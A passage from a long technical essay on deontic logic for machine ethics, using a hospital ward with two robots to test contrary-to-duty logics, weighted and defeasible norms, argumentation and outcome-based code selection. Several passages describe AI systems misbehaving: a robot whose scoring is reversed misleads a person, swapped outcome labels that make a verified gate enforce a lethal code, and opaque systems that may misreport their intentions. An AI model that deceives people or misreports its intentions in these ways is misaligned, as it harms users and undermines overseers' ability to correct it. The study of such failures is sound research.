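Version 1 has exactly the same form as the surgery example, so the same contradiction follows. Version 2 avoids the contradiction but has a serious drawback, because it implies that the man ought not to be punished even though he is a thief. In every ideal world he doesn't steal, and in every ideal world where he doesn't steal he goes unpunished.

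Furbach and colleagues prefer version 3, the only consistent one that puts OB in the conclusion of each conditional. It implies both that the thief ought to be punished and that he ought not to steal, so in the ideal worlds he is punished for a theft he didn't commit. Shea-Blymyer describes the same result, known as the pragmatic oddity, for someone who ought to help a friend and also ought to apologise for not helping. If the engineer adds the reasonable rule that nobody ought to be punished without having stolen, OB(punish → steal), version 3 becomes inconsistent too.

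The "if" in version 3 causes another problem. In classical logic, a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. Since the man steals, "if he doesn't steal, he ought to be punished" is true, and so is the rule in the table. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, reject this way of writing conditional duties for that reason.

Dates can separate some of the conflicting duties. You ought to help your friend until Tuesday, and from Wednesday you ought to apologise. Dates work less well for the surgery, because Jones has to tell the patient before the operation, when he has not yet committed the breach.

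Logics designed for contrary-to-duty obligations also need checking. The reference list of *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) records the history of one. José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed it in 1997, Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen reported a conflict between some of its conditions in 2017, and Carmo and Jones published a revised logic in 2022.

### Conditional dominance oughts

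Horty's dominance ought has a conditional form that handles some breaches better. To find out what R ought to do given X, we:

1. keep only those of R's options that leave X possible;
2. compare them only in the worlds where X is true;
3. discard every option that another one strictly dominates.

R ought to see to it that P, given X, if all the remaining options guarantee P.

Shea-Blymyer applies this to a rule about holiday cottages. There must be no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white. Suppose having no fence is worth 9, a white fence 8 and a fence of another colour 7. The owner ought to have no fence, since 9 is the highest value. If there is a fence, we compare only 8 and 7, so it ought to be white. Both duties hold at once without contradiction, even while she is putting up a fence.

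Shea-Blymyer says that SDL can't express this case because the existence of the fence would imply that there ought to be one. That argument misuses the SDL rule for theorems, which doesn't apply to ordinary facts such as the existence of a fence. SDL has trouble with the case for a different reason. If there ought to be a white fence, and every white fence in the ideal worlds is a fence, it follows in SDL that there ought to be a fence.

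The conditional ought fails once the breach is settled. If the fence is there whatever the owner does, then she "ought" to see to it that there is a fence, because in this logic agents ought to see to whatever is settled. This contradicts her duty to have no fence, so any statement can again be derived. Shea-Blymyer objects that people reason easily about norms they cannot fulfil, and would still paint the fence white. On the ward, R2's duty to deliver the drug by six leads to the same contradiction once six passes without a delivery.

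It also cannot resolve genuine dilemmas. We could rewrite the clash between J* and O* as two conditional duties, so that R1 ought to end life support given J* and ought to keep it on given O*. These duties are consistent, since J* and O* needn't hold in the same worlds. But tonight both hold, and neither conditional determines what R1 ought to do given both.

### Ranked and weighted rules

The simplest way to settle a clash is to rank the rules. Under Asimov's laws of robotics, for example, a robot must obey orders unless they conflict with the law against harming people. If O* and J* are ranked, the robots ignore the lower-ranked code wherever the two clash, so the outcome is (+!!) if O* outranks J* and (-!!) if J* outranks O*.

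Overseers could also rank rule by rule, for instance by putting H1's life above the transplants but the budget above H2's comfort. R1 and R2 each face one conflict that can go either way, so there are four possible rankings, and each produces a different one of the four outcomes. The proof of (+!!) is still valid under the right ranking, but the outcome now depends on the ranking rather than on the choice of code, and the ranking needs its own justification.

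Engesser and Ciabattoni give each norm a numerical weight, and the agent picks the decision whose violations have the lowest total weight. In their logic an act can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction, because the logic treats "A is obligatory" and "A is forbidden" as unrelated atoms and applies them only to single acts, not to combinations such as "A and B".

Suppose the duty to keep H1's life support on weighs 10 and the duty to end it weighs 6, while delaying H2's drug weighs 3 and delivering it on time weighs 2. The costs are:

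| R1 | R2 | Duties broken | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps life support on | delivers on time | end, delay | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| keeps life support on | delays | end, deliver | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| ends life support | delivers on time | keep, delay | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| ends life support | delays | keep, deliver | 10 + 2 = 12 |

H1 lives and H2 stays in pain. If the duty to delay weighed 1 instead of 3, the robots would deliver the drug. The guarantee used to be that the robots break no duty, but now it is that no other decision would break duties with a lower total weight. Adding up weights also allows many minor duties to outweigh a major one, unless the engineers choose the numbers to prevent it.

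Weights resolve the Jones case. If he doesn't operate, he breaks one norm, and telling the patient that he will operate breaks a second. Keeping quiet therefore gives a lower total weight of broken norms, whatever positive weights the two norms have. When more norms interact, the engineers have to choose the weights carefully.

The same work covers norms that depend on what an agent believes. An autonomous car ought to move right if an emergency vehicle approaches from behind (weight 1), and must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2). The car believes that an emergency vehicle is coming but can't tell whether there is a cyclist. Engesser and Ciabattoni assume the worst case, in which moving right violates the norm of weight 2 and staying put violates the norm of weight 1, so the car stays put. If there is no cyclist, moving would have been better.

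They remove this mismatch by rewriting the norms in terms of the car's beliefs. The car ought to move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist, and must not move right if it can't rule one out. The two norms can no longer conflict. If the car's beliefs are accurate, the best decision given those beliefs is also the best decision given the facts.

That result is weaker than it sounds. In their example there is no cyclist, yet the car blocks the emergency vehicle with a violation cost of zero. A car whose sensors were too poor to ever rule out a cyclist would comply perfectly and never give way. Rewriting R2's duties in this way would excuse it from delivering a drug whenever it could not rule out an allergy, so someone would have to add a duty to check.

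Engesser and Ciabattoni show how to translate such problems, in polynomial time, into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem in which a solution must satisfy some constraints and incurs a penalty for breaking others. They had not yet implemented the translation.

### Rules with exceptions

A ranking can also be part of the reasoning itself. A defeasible rule supports its conclusion unless a stronger rule or a new fact defeats it. In Horty's version, the rules are defaults of the form "X is a reason for Y". Defaults have priorities, and some defaults can set the priorities of others. A stronger default defeats a weaker one when it applies and supports a conflicting conclusion.

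On the ward, J* and O* supply four defaults, two for each robot. If a further default gives priority to preserving life, R1 ought to keep the life support on. If no priorities apply, we can accept one default from each clashing pair, which gives four acceptable sets of conclusions. Horty describes two ways to read duties off such sets:

- Something is a duty if it belongs to at least one acceptable set. R1 then ought to end life support and also ought to keep it on, though it has no duty to do both together.
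- Something is a duty only if it belongs to all of them. R1 then has no duty either way, and H1 loses the protection of O*.

Defeasible reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that adding premises can remove a conclusion. Hospitals often want this. If H1 has signed a refusal of further treatment, R1's duty to keep the life support on should probably lapse. But a forged refusal, or one filed under the wrong name, would also cancel the duty. Unlike a classical proof, which stays valid when facts are added, a defeasible proof of a duty holds only for the facts on file. Engineers also cannot trust a duty that the prover derives from only some of the premises, because an omitted premise may contain the exception.

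*Rightful Machines* recommends handling conflicts of duty with answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver looks for sets of conclusions that satisfy all of a program's rules, including rules that depend on the absence of information. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) also uses answer set programming and writes norms as constraints that other rules can preempt, which avoids Chisholm's paradox.

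Shea-Blymyer reports an objection to using exceptions to handle breaches. If the logic cancels a duty once nobody can fulfil it, the record no longer shows whether the agent broke the duty or had permission to ignore it. A hospital investigating why H2's drug was late needs to know which of these happened.

Sometimes the rules change because people change their minds. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, imagine a woman, Karli, who first says "Do not share my medical records" and later allows an assistant to tell her husband about her prescriptions. In the stricter of their two settings, every act is forbidden unless the person has given a permission that still stands. A prohibition defeats a permission in two cases:

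- The prohibition came later and covers everything that the permission covers.
- The prohibition covers the act in question but not everything that the permission covers. It then wins whether it came earlier or later.

Karli's permission about prescriptions still holds because she gave it after the broader ban. If she had issued the ban afterwards, it would have cancelled the permission. If she says "You may share my medical records" and "Do not upset my husband", in either order, the assistant may share the records only when doing so doesn't upset him.

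Olson and colleagues prove that their rules never make an act both permissible and impermissible in the same context. They also built a dialogue agent, SocialBot, and tested it on 1,536 synthetic conversations covering every type of conflict in their scheme. In one conversation, Plato says he likes juice and soda, forbids sharing his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then allows sharing his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot should reply that it can't say. SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 cases, though the only act in the test was sharing a preference.

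Their calculus handles the norms of one person, so to apply it to the hospital conflict we have to imagine a single overseer who tells R1 both to end the life support and not to end it. The two norms cover exactly the same act, so only their order matters. R1 may end the life support if the instruction to do so comes last, but not if the prohibition does. Because the calculus treats obligations as mere permissions, R1 is never required to end the life support, but R2 is never required to bring H2's drug either. Letting the latest norm win makes sense for Karli's own medical records, but it is a dangerous way to choose between two codes when anyone with access can add the latest norm.

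### Logics that tolerate dilemmas

A logic can represent the clash without settling it and without exploding. In Bas van Fraassen's 1973 account, something ought to be the case if it follows from some consistent selection of the commands in force. "End the life support" is a consistent selection, and so is "keep it on", so R1 ought to end the life support and also ought to keep it on. No consistent selection contains both commands, so it doesn't follow that R1 ought to do both together. The account therefore gives up agglomeration, the SDL principle that OB P and OB Q together imply OB(P and Q).

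Explosion no longer occurs, so the prover can't derive that R1 ought to give H1 the wrong injection. But "keep life support on" and "deliver on time" form a consistent selection, so the best outcome ought to occur. "End life support" and "delay" are also consistent, so the worst outcome ought to occur too. The same holds for the remaining outcomes, which follow from the two mixed selections. The four queries about J* and O* would therefore all return yes, as they did under explosion.

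Lou Goble weakened a different principle, that a duty extends to whatever it logically implies. In one of Goble's logics, a duty to do P extends to whatever P logically implies only if P is also permitted. Under J* and O*, keeping the life support on is obligatory but not permitted, because ending it is also obligatory. This blocks the step from R1's duty to the best outcome and the step from the opposite duty to the worst, so the prover establishes neither outcome. That is a better answer for an overseer deciding whether to deploy the robots.

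Neither logic can be combined with the compliance assumption. If R1 does whatever it ought to do, it both ends the life support and keeps it on, so the contradiction is now in the facts rather than the duties. Overseers who adopt such a logic have to replace the assumption with a rule about which duty the robot fulfils, so they again need a ranking or some other way to choose.

### Arguments among stakeholders

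Someone must weigh the reasons behind J* and O* before ranking them. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) presents a system that compares the reasons directly. Each stakeholder supplies norms, each norm promotes certain values, and the system builds arguments from the norms. An argument can attack another by supporting the opposite conclusion, by disputing an assumption, or by showing that a rule doesn't apply.

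Their example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The arguments are:

- A, from the parents: tell us, and leave the police out of it.
- B, from the law: alert the police, because the act is illegal.
- C, from the manufacturer: protect the customers' privacy.
- D, from the child: if the use is medical, the rule that makes it illegal doesn't apply.
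- E, from an observation: the use is recreational.

E defeats D. The system then looks for sets of arguments in which no argument attacks another, every attack from outside is answered, and nothing can be added without breaking these conditions. There are two, {B, E} and {A, C, E}, so the attacks alone don't decide whether to call the police.

To choose between the sets, the system compares the values behind them. Liao and colleagues rank legality highest, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of consumers and health. They consider two rules for comparing whole sets of values. Under the "democratic" rule, set A is at least as good as set B if, for each value in B, A contains one that ranks at least as high. Legality ranks above every value on the parents' side, so the house calls the police. Under the "elitist" rule, A is at least as good as B if B contains some value that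 ranks no higher than any value in A. Health is the lowest value and appears on both sides, so each set is at least as good as the other and they tie. Whether the house reports the child therefore depends on which comparison rule the system uses, a technical choice few parents would know about.

Suppose four stakeholders disagree about the hospital case. The transplant team argues for ending H1's life support and H1's family argues for keeping it on, while the finance office argues for delaying H2's drug and H2 argues for delivering it. Each argument attacks its opposite, so there are four largest acceptable sets, one for each combination of decisions. If a pharmacist then reports that a cheap version of the drug has arrived, the report attacks the finance office's argument. If nobody can answer it, the argument for delay is defeated without any ranking, but the dispute about H1 remains.

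Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) developed the design further in *The Jiminy Advisor*. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), Jiminy first checks how the stakeholders' arguments relate to one another, then combines their norms in case their joint expertise resolves the dilemma. It applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the context only if both steps fail. The system can also explain a decision by showing which attacks on it failed. But a new argument can defeat an attacking argument and so revive a conclusion that the system had rejected, so any guarantee covers only the arguments submitted so far.

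### Conflicting reports

Some contradictions concern facts. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, consider an AI adjudicator that receives reports from many other artificial agents. One reports that a proposition is true, another that it is false, and a third that neither should be believed and something else is likely instead. They regard inconsistency in such a setting as virtually certain, and the adjudicator may still have to make a recommendation soon.

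They require the adjudicator to withdraw conclusions as new information comes in, to resolve inconsistencies or reason despite them, and to use probabilities or degrees of strength. It must also produce arguments in which a machine can check every step, even if the step is only probable. They find that earlier systems do not meet these requirements. OSCAR, built by the philosopher John Pollock, gives each statement a strength between 0 and 1 and lets a statement defeat only weaker ones, but it has no explicit rules for its inductive steps. ASPIC+, a general framework for argumentation, separates strict rules from defeasible ones, which create only a presumption. They object that this conflicts with their requirement that a machine can check every inference.

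Adjudication could resolve the conflict between J* and O* if it comes from a clerical error. For example, one software agent might report that J* is in force because it read an old draft, while another read the signed order for O*. The adjudicator would give the signed order more strength and conclude that only O* is in force. The proof of (+!!) then works, but its first premise is now only probable, so the best outcome is no more certain than the adjudicator's conclusion. If the hospital did adopt both codes, both reports are true and the adjudicator has no error to correct.

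### When a harm may be accepted

Sometimes every available act does some harm. The doctrine of double effect is a long-standing ethical principle about when a person may cause harm in the course of doing good. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), turned it into a test that a machine can run. They chose it partly because experiments had found that people's judgments about moral dilemmas follow it, whatever their background. An act passes if:

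1. it is not forbidden for other reasons;
2. its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than a set amount;
3. the agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones;
4. the bad effects are not a means to the good ones;
5. the agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to act this way.

They formalised the first four conditions and left out the fifth, which requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different.

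The program tests the fourth condition by deleting every premise that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect counts as a means to the good one.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried the test on two versions of the trolley problem. In both, a runaway trolley will kill two people unless the agent intervenes. In one version, the agent can switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill a third person. If we delete the third person from the premises, switching tracks still saves the two, so the third person's death is a side effect and the act passes. In the other version, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing the third person in front of it. If we delete that person, nothing stops the trolley, so the death is a means and the act fails. The formal scenarios contained 39 and 38 formulas, and each stage of the computation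 took about a second or less.

The doctrine clearly rules out ending H1's life support to use her organs, even if code J is in force and does not forbid it. Five lives outweigh one, and the second condition holds. But if we delete H1 from the premises, there are no organs and the five patients die, so the harm to her is a means of saving them. Code J could therefore oblige R1 to do something that the doctrine forbids.

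H2's pain is harder to classify as a means or a side effect. Intuitively, it is a side effect, because the hospital saves money by withholding an expensive drug. But if the premise about the savings mentions H2, the program counts the pain as a means, because deleting H2 also removes the savings. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition is far from perfect and becomes less intuitive when the same objects appear in both effects.

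The doctrine can't settle the conflict between J* and O* by itself. O* forbids R1 to end the life support, and J* forbids R1 to keep it on. Either choice fails the doctrine's first condition, so someone has to resolve the conflict before applying the doctrine.

Applying the test also requires knowing what the machine intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so its act fails the test while the other car's identical act passes. Intentions are easy to read in a planner with explicit goals, but not in a system that reveals only its inputs and actions. If the overseers ask such a system to state its intentions, the result depends on whether it answers honestly.

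## Choosing the code and ranking the outcomes

A ranking of J* and O* settles a conflict between codes that a hospital has already adopted. Bringsjord and colleagues also want their method to help earlier, when the overseers are still deciding which code to adopt. They call this step meta-reasoning, because the prover reasons about codes and not only within one. It has four steps:

1. List the candidate codes.
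2. Rank the possible outcomes and pick out the best one.
3. Suppose each code in turn, together with the other premises, and ask the prover whether the best outcome follows.
4. Put in force the code for which the answer is yes.

In the ward example, only one of the four queries returns yes, so O* takes effect. The prover carries out only the third step. People supply the list of codes and the ranking of outcomes, and the fourth step works only if exactly one code passes.

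### What is on the list

The four candidates are fewer than half of the codes that the overseers could have written about the same two acts. For each act, a code can require it, forbid it or leave it open, which gives nine codes. The table shows which outcomes remain open under each if the robots comply:

| | R2 ought to deliver the drug | R2 ought to delay it | No duty for R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
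| **R1 ought to keep life support on** | O*: (+!!) | unlisted: (-) | unlisted: (+!!), (-) |
| **R1 ought to end it** | unlisted: (-!) | J*: (-!!) | J: (-!), (-!!) |
| **No duty for R1** | O: (+!!), (-!) | unlisted: (-), (-!!) | unlisted: all four |

Only O* guarantees (+!!), so the short list happened to do no harm here. But four of the nine codes guarantee a single outcome, and each guarantees a different one, so once the overseers decide which outcome is best, they have in effect chosen the code.

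The list matters more if O* is missing from it. None of J, J* and O guarantees the best outcome, so the search finds no code to install. The overseers could then ask which codes at least rule out the worst outcome, and O would pass. An unlisted code that obliges R1 to keep the life support on and leaves R2 free would be a better fallback, because it rules out both outcomes in which H1 dies. The prover can't suggest this code because it only tests codes that somebody has written down. Engineers couldn't list every code for a real ward either, since with twenty acts instead of two there are three to the power of twenty codes, or about 3.5 billion.

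Too many codes can also pass. The proof of (+!!) still works for every extension of O*, even one that obliges R1 to give H1 the wrong injection. Before running the search, the overseers would have to foresee this problem and describe the outcomes in more detail, so that (+!!) applies only if H1 gets the right injection.

### Swapping the labels

Suppose an engineer exchanges the best and worst labels and changes nothing else. The premises now include "if R1 ends life support and R2 delays the drug, then (+!!)". The prover goes through the same steps as before:

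1. Suppose that J* is in force.
2. Then J is in force, so R1 ought to end life support.
3. J* also obliges R2 to delay the drug.
4. By the compliance assumption, both robots do so.
5. So (+!!).

The other three codes fail, and O* now guarantees (-!!). The procedure therefore installs J*, and every step of the proof is valid. The judgement that H1 should live and H2 should get pain relief came from the two outcome formulas that the engineer changed, not from the logic.

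The overseers could reasonably disagree about the original ranking, even if nobody would sincerely swap the labels. The ranking leaves out the five people waiting for H1's organs. Bringsjord and colleagues describe the top outcome as "what is desired, obviously", yet the five may well die after it. Someone who counts only lives would prefer the two outcomes in which R1 ends the life support, since one person dies and five live. J and J* each guarantee that R1 does this, so both pass that person's test and O* fails it. If the same person breaks the tie between the two outcomes by H2's comfort, the best one is (-!), which no listed code guarantees. If they break it by money, the search selects J*.

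J therefore fails the original test because the overseers ranked the outcomes by an ethical view that J's supporters reject. This failure is a good reason to reject J if the overseers are right about killing H1. But it gives J's supporters no new reason to reject it, because the disagreement about the codes has only become a disagreement about how to label the outcomes.

Other verified designs start from a given ranking too. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield built a model of a robot's "consequence engine", which chooses among possible actions by predicting their results. They used model checking, an automatic search through a system's possible states, to verify that the engine protects humans from harm whenever it can. Their language for such engines ranks individuals first and outcomes second. They acknowledge that it relies on somebody having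 already set suitable priorities, and that it can't work out ethical actions from first principles.

Overseers who test each duty against several values separately may still have to rank those values. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, sketch a test in which each value has a minimum acceptable level. An obligation is strongly acceptable if the required act reaches the minimum for every value, strongly unacceptable if it reaches none, and weakly acceptable otherwise. Suppose the hospital's values are H2's comfort and the budget. Delivering the expensive drug meets the minimum for comfort but not for the budget, while delaying it does the reverse. Both duties are weakly acceptable, so the overseers still have to decide which value matters more.

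### Duties chosen for their results

O* consists of two duties and mentions no outcomes, but the overseers choose it for its consequences. This resembles rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the rules whose general acceptance has the best consequences. In a footnote, Bringsjord and colleagues recall that philosophers introduced a related view, rule utilitarianism, as an antidote to naive act utilitarianism, some forms of which approve of killing one patient to save several.

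The selection is arguably consequentialist because the query refers only to the outcome, not to how a code produces it. A code that produced the same outcome but also required R1 to lie to H1's family would pass, just as O* does.

A defender of duties can answer that the outcomes on this ward only describe conduct. The proof of (+!!) uses only the facts that R1 keeps the life support on and R2 delivers the drug, and no facts about what happens afterwards. A Kantian could rank this outcome first without adding up any benefits, because nobody in it uses H1 merely as a means.

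This answer works for the ward but not in general. Suppose two other robots are each about to kill a patient, and R1 can stop them only by ending H1's life support. If all the robots share a ranking on which one killing is better than two, the search favours a code that obliges R1 to kill. Someone who thinks R1 must not kill, whatever the others do, could rank R1's killing below the other two killings. But if all the robots share that ranking, the search would favour a code under which another robot kills to stop R1. This person needs a separate ranking for each robot, with that robot's own killings at the bottom. Bringsjord and colleagues describe the outcomes as "from the standpoint of each ethical agent", which would allow separate rankings, but they give both robots a single list. As published, the selection step is consequentialist in form, though the ranking may reflect a concern for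 duties.

In Sileno and Zurek's model of an agent, norms determine which acts are acceptable, and values determine which of those is best. A purely consequentialist agent treats every act as acceptable and picks the one with the highest value. A purely deontic agent has no values to maximise, so it can pick any acceptable act. By this standard, the robots under O* are purely deontic, while the overseers treat every listed code as acceptable and choose between them by outcome.

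Suppose the overseers also discard any code that obliges a robot to end life support without authorisation. The prover can apply this constraint by checking whether each code entails Ought(R1, term). This eliminates J and J* before anyone compares outcomes. It also protects the hospital against the swapped labels, because the search would then find no code to install instead of installing J*. The constraint is as much an ethical judgement as the ranking, but an engineer would have to get both wrong for J* to pass.

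Turning a ranking into duties also loses information. Sileno and Zurek show that one can convert a consequentialist agent into a deontic one by obliging it to take the best act in each situation or forbidding acts whose value falls below a threshold, but they call the conversion lossy. An agent that still has its values can revise its estimate of an act when it sees the results, while an agent with only the duties can't. If H2's drug turns out to be contaminated, R2 still has the duty to deliver it, even though doing so no longer serves the overseers' purpose in choosing O*. Somebody therefore has to keep checking whether the duties promote the values behind them.

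### Neutrality between ethical theories

Bringsjord and colleagues claim to take no side between ethical theories, and this is true of the prover, which derives the consequences of a utilitarian, Kantian or divine-command code in the same way. Overseers who don't care about outcomes can also skip the search for the best outcome and install a code on other grounds.

Critics can reply that the 2006 paper arrives at O* through this search, and that some ethical theories don't allow a code to be chosen by its outcomes. A divine command theorist believes a code has authority because God commanded it, while a Kantian believes it has authority because its maxims pass a test of consistency. Neither would give up a code on learning that a rival leads to better outcomes on the ward.

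The choice of logic supports the same conclusion only weakly. Bringsjord and colleagues describe the logic of the hospital example as Horty's "utilitarian formulation", and Horty's dominance ought does derive duties from the values of possible histories. But the hospital codes state their duties outright, so no proof about them uses those values, and Lyon and van Berkel's models of the same logic don't use them either.

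Bringsjord and colleagues make one substantive ethical assumption in passing, that any candidate theory will tend to treat harm to humans as unacceptable except in extreme cases. But their own code J requires R1 to kill a recovering patient.

Overseers who reject selection by outcome can instead ask whether a code entails that R1 ought to keep the life support on and that R2 ought to deliver the drug. O* is again the only listed code that passes, and the proof needs neither the outcome formulas nor the compliance assumption. Overseers can check a code with two rules this way just by reading it, but for a code with hundreds, a proof could reveal whether the rules jointly impose a duty that no single rule states. The method can therefore accommodate theories of duty, provided that the overseers choose the question as well as the code.

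### A robot that compares deontic logics

In 2011 the philosopher Gert-Jan Lokhorst proposed letting the robot do part of the selection itself. A robot's moral standards may be inconsistent, incomplete or otherwise unsatisfactory, depending partly on the principles of reasoning it uses. Lokhorst therefore designed a "meta-ethical robot" that examines its own deontic logic and rejects that logic if the wrong things can be proved in it.

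The robot keeps the five deontic principles of Ernst Mally's failed 1926 system. What varies is the logic of "if ... then" underneath them. The robot can switch between seven such logics, and it tests each combination on four formulas. The first three are undesirable and the fourth is desirable:

- P → OB P. If the medicine is late, it ought to be late.
- OB P → P. If the medicine ought to be on time, it is on time.
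- OB(P or Q) → (OB P or OB Q). If the patient ought to get a tablet or an injection, then one of them in particular is obligatory.
- OB P → not OB not-P. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

A theorem prover looks for proofs while two other programs look for countermodels. The robot accepts a logic once it has countermodels to the first three formulas and a proof of the fourth. It rejects the logic as soon as one of these tests goes the other way. Lokhorst reports these results, where "yes" means that the formula is provable:

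| Logic of "if ... then" | P → OB P | OB P → P | OB(P or Q) → (OB P or OB Q) | OB P → not OB not-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak strict implication | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Łukasiewicz's infinite-valued logic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Heyting's intuitionistic logic | yes | no | no | yes |
| R | no | no | no | no |
| RM | no | no | yes | no |
| RM3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| KR | no | no | no | yes |

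The last four are relevance logics or close relatives of them, designed so that "if P then Q" can be a theorem only if P has some bearing on Q. Only KR passes all four tests. Most of the work was easy, but for Łukasiewicz's logic the prover took several hours to find two of the proofs, each about a hundred lines long. R and KR are undecidable, so a search for a proof may never end, which Lokhorst concedes would be fatal for a robot in a hospital.

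Under the second test, Lokhorst's robot would reject the hospital robots' logic if an engineer added the compliance assumption to it as an axiom.

The winner depends on the tests, just as the choice of code depends on the ranking. Lokhorst suggests a further test, that a logic should never let the robot derive duties from plain facts, and notes that R is the only one of the seven to pass it. If the robot used this test in place of the fourth, it would choose R. If it used all five tests, it would reject all seven logics. KR's failure here is serious, because KR is R with the extra axiom that a contradiction implies everything. If one record shows that H2 has an allergy and another shows that H2 has none, the robot can use KR to derive any duty, and none of the robot's four tests checks for this.

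One objection is that this is logic about logics, not ethics. No test mentions patients, pain or killing, and a logic that passes all four would work as readily with J* as with O*. In the method's defence, the relation between what is and what ought to be is an old topic in meta-ethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could justify them. Filtering logics is also useful because a bad logic can produce terrible duties from harmless premises, as in the derivation that a patient's heart ought to have stopped. But the robot doesn't discover that OB P → P is undesirable, because Lokhorst gave it the four criteria, which he took from Mally and Mally's commentators. People would also have to supply any ethical criterion, such as that no acceptable system may prove that R1 ought to kill H1.

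### Who sets the code

If the robots reliably comply, whoever sets the code determines what happens on the ward. The 2006 paper is inconsistent about who sets it. In most places human overseers select the code, but the hospital example introduces the four codes as candidates for selection "by our two robots". Even if the robots ran the search, the result would depend on the list and the labels, so they would have little power compared with whoever writes those, perhaps an engineer the overseers have never met.

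Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed with real machines how little has to change. Two small humanoid robots played a game with two buttons, one of which won a reward. One robot stood in for a person who didn't know which button to choose. The other knew, and it had an "ethical layer" that predicted the result of each action open to it and scored the results. The researchers tried three ways of scoring:

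- By the result for the person. When the person headed for the wrong button, the robot pointed out the right one.
- By the result for the robot itself. It went to the winning button and ignored the person's choice.
- By the result for the person with the sign reversed. When the person headed for the right button, the robot directed her to the wrong one, and when she was already going wrong it did nothing.

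The three versions differed in a single line of code. The experiment shows that a robot can use the same ability to predict what someone will do, and what would benefit her, to help her or to cheat her. Reversing the sign corresponds to swapping (+!!) and (-!!). The experiment doesn't measure how much harm such a robot could do to people, because the game was simple and the "person" was programmed to follow the robot's advice.

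Vanderelst and Winfield considered a technical safeguard in which a robot must confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shuts down if the check fails. They thought this was feasible but unlikely to deter a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that preventing misuse is beyond the scope of engineering and requires governance backed by legislation. Without such governance, they argued, work on ethical robots will increase the risk of malpractice.

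The last claim is harder to establish than the others. A company that wants a robot to outwit customers has commercial reasons to build the prediction software anyway, so the added risk depends on how much of that software comes from research on ethical robots. The worry is clearer for formal codes, because a gate that reliably enforces O* will enforce J* just as reliably if someone swaps the codes, and will then block the robot's other software from doing anything kinder.

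Formal codes do have an advantage for the legislation that Vanderelst and Winfield want, because an inspector can read the list of codes and the outcome formulas, rerun the proof and see that somebody has put H1's death at the top. The inspector also needs evidence that the robot is running the code on file. A secure server could help with this, but whoever controls the server would then hold some of the power.

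Developers of language models now make similar choices among codes written in ordinary language. In September 2026, for example, Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that the draft puts predictable safety and control ahead of all-purpose superintelligence and autonomy, and that users can't override its red lines. Under the draft, models must accept correction and shutdown by authorised people. Microsoft invited public comments for six weeks and plans to use a revised version to guide model development from 2027.

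The companies' codes differ on contested questions. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft says its AI is not conscious, while Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude calls the company "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude can have moral status. In each case the developer chooses the code, as the overseers do on the ward.

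Microsoft's draft counts any violation of the code as a failure, even if the model completes its task. The company can train and test its models against that standard, but the standard doesn't prove how they will behave. Training a model on a written code doesn't ensure that it will follow the code, which a proof would have to assume, and no theorem prover has derived the models' conduct from the text.

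## Turning principles and situations into premises

Both the principles of a code and the facts of a situation are hard to turn into premises. For example, Asimov's First Law is a single sentence, but much can go wrong in formalizing it.

### Asimov's First Law as a formula

With most of its symbols replaced by words, the formula that Bringsjord and colleagues sketched for the First Law is:

For every robot x, every human y and every state of affairs p: if p would injure y, then Ought(x, not-p).

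They don't check the formula against the principles of the logic they use for the hospital. In that logic, an agent ought to do something only if it can, but the formula makes every robot responsible for preventing every injury to anyone.

The two hospital robots are enough to produce a contradiction. Let "late" mean that H2's pain drug is late.

1. R2 is able to delay the drug, so Possible Does(R2, late).
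2. A late drug would injure H2, so by the First Law Ought(R1, not-late).
3. Ought implies can, so Possible Does(R1, not-late).
4. Agents are independent, so R1 and R2 can exercise these two options at once. The drug would then be both late and not late.

The contradiction arises even if R2 never delays the drug, because R1 can't guarantee that the drug arrives on time if R2 is able to delay it. With the First Law among its premises, the prover could therefore derive that R1 may end H1's life support.

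A weaker meaning of "can" doesn't solve the First Law's problem. In one version that van Berkel and Lyon list, a duty requires only that what it demands is still possible, by whatever means. The drug could still be on time, so R1's duty meets this requirement. But both patients are in intensive care because of trauma that nobody can now undo. The First Law obliges R1 to see to it that the trauma didn't happen, which contradicts even this version. Two other versions require only that an agent ought to be able to do what it ought to do. If the logic contains nothing stronger, the contradiction disappears, but R1 has duties it can't meet, so the compliance assumption is false.

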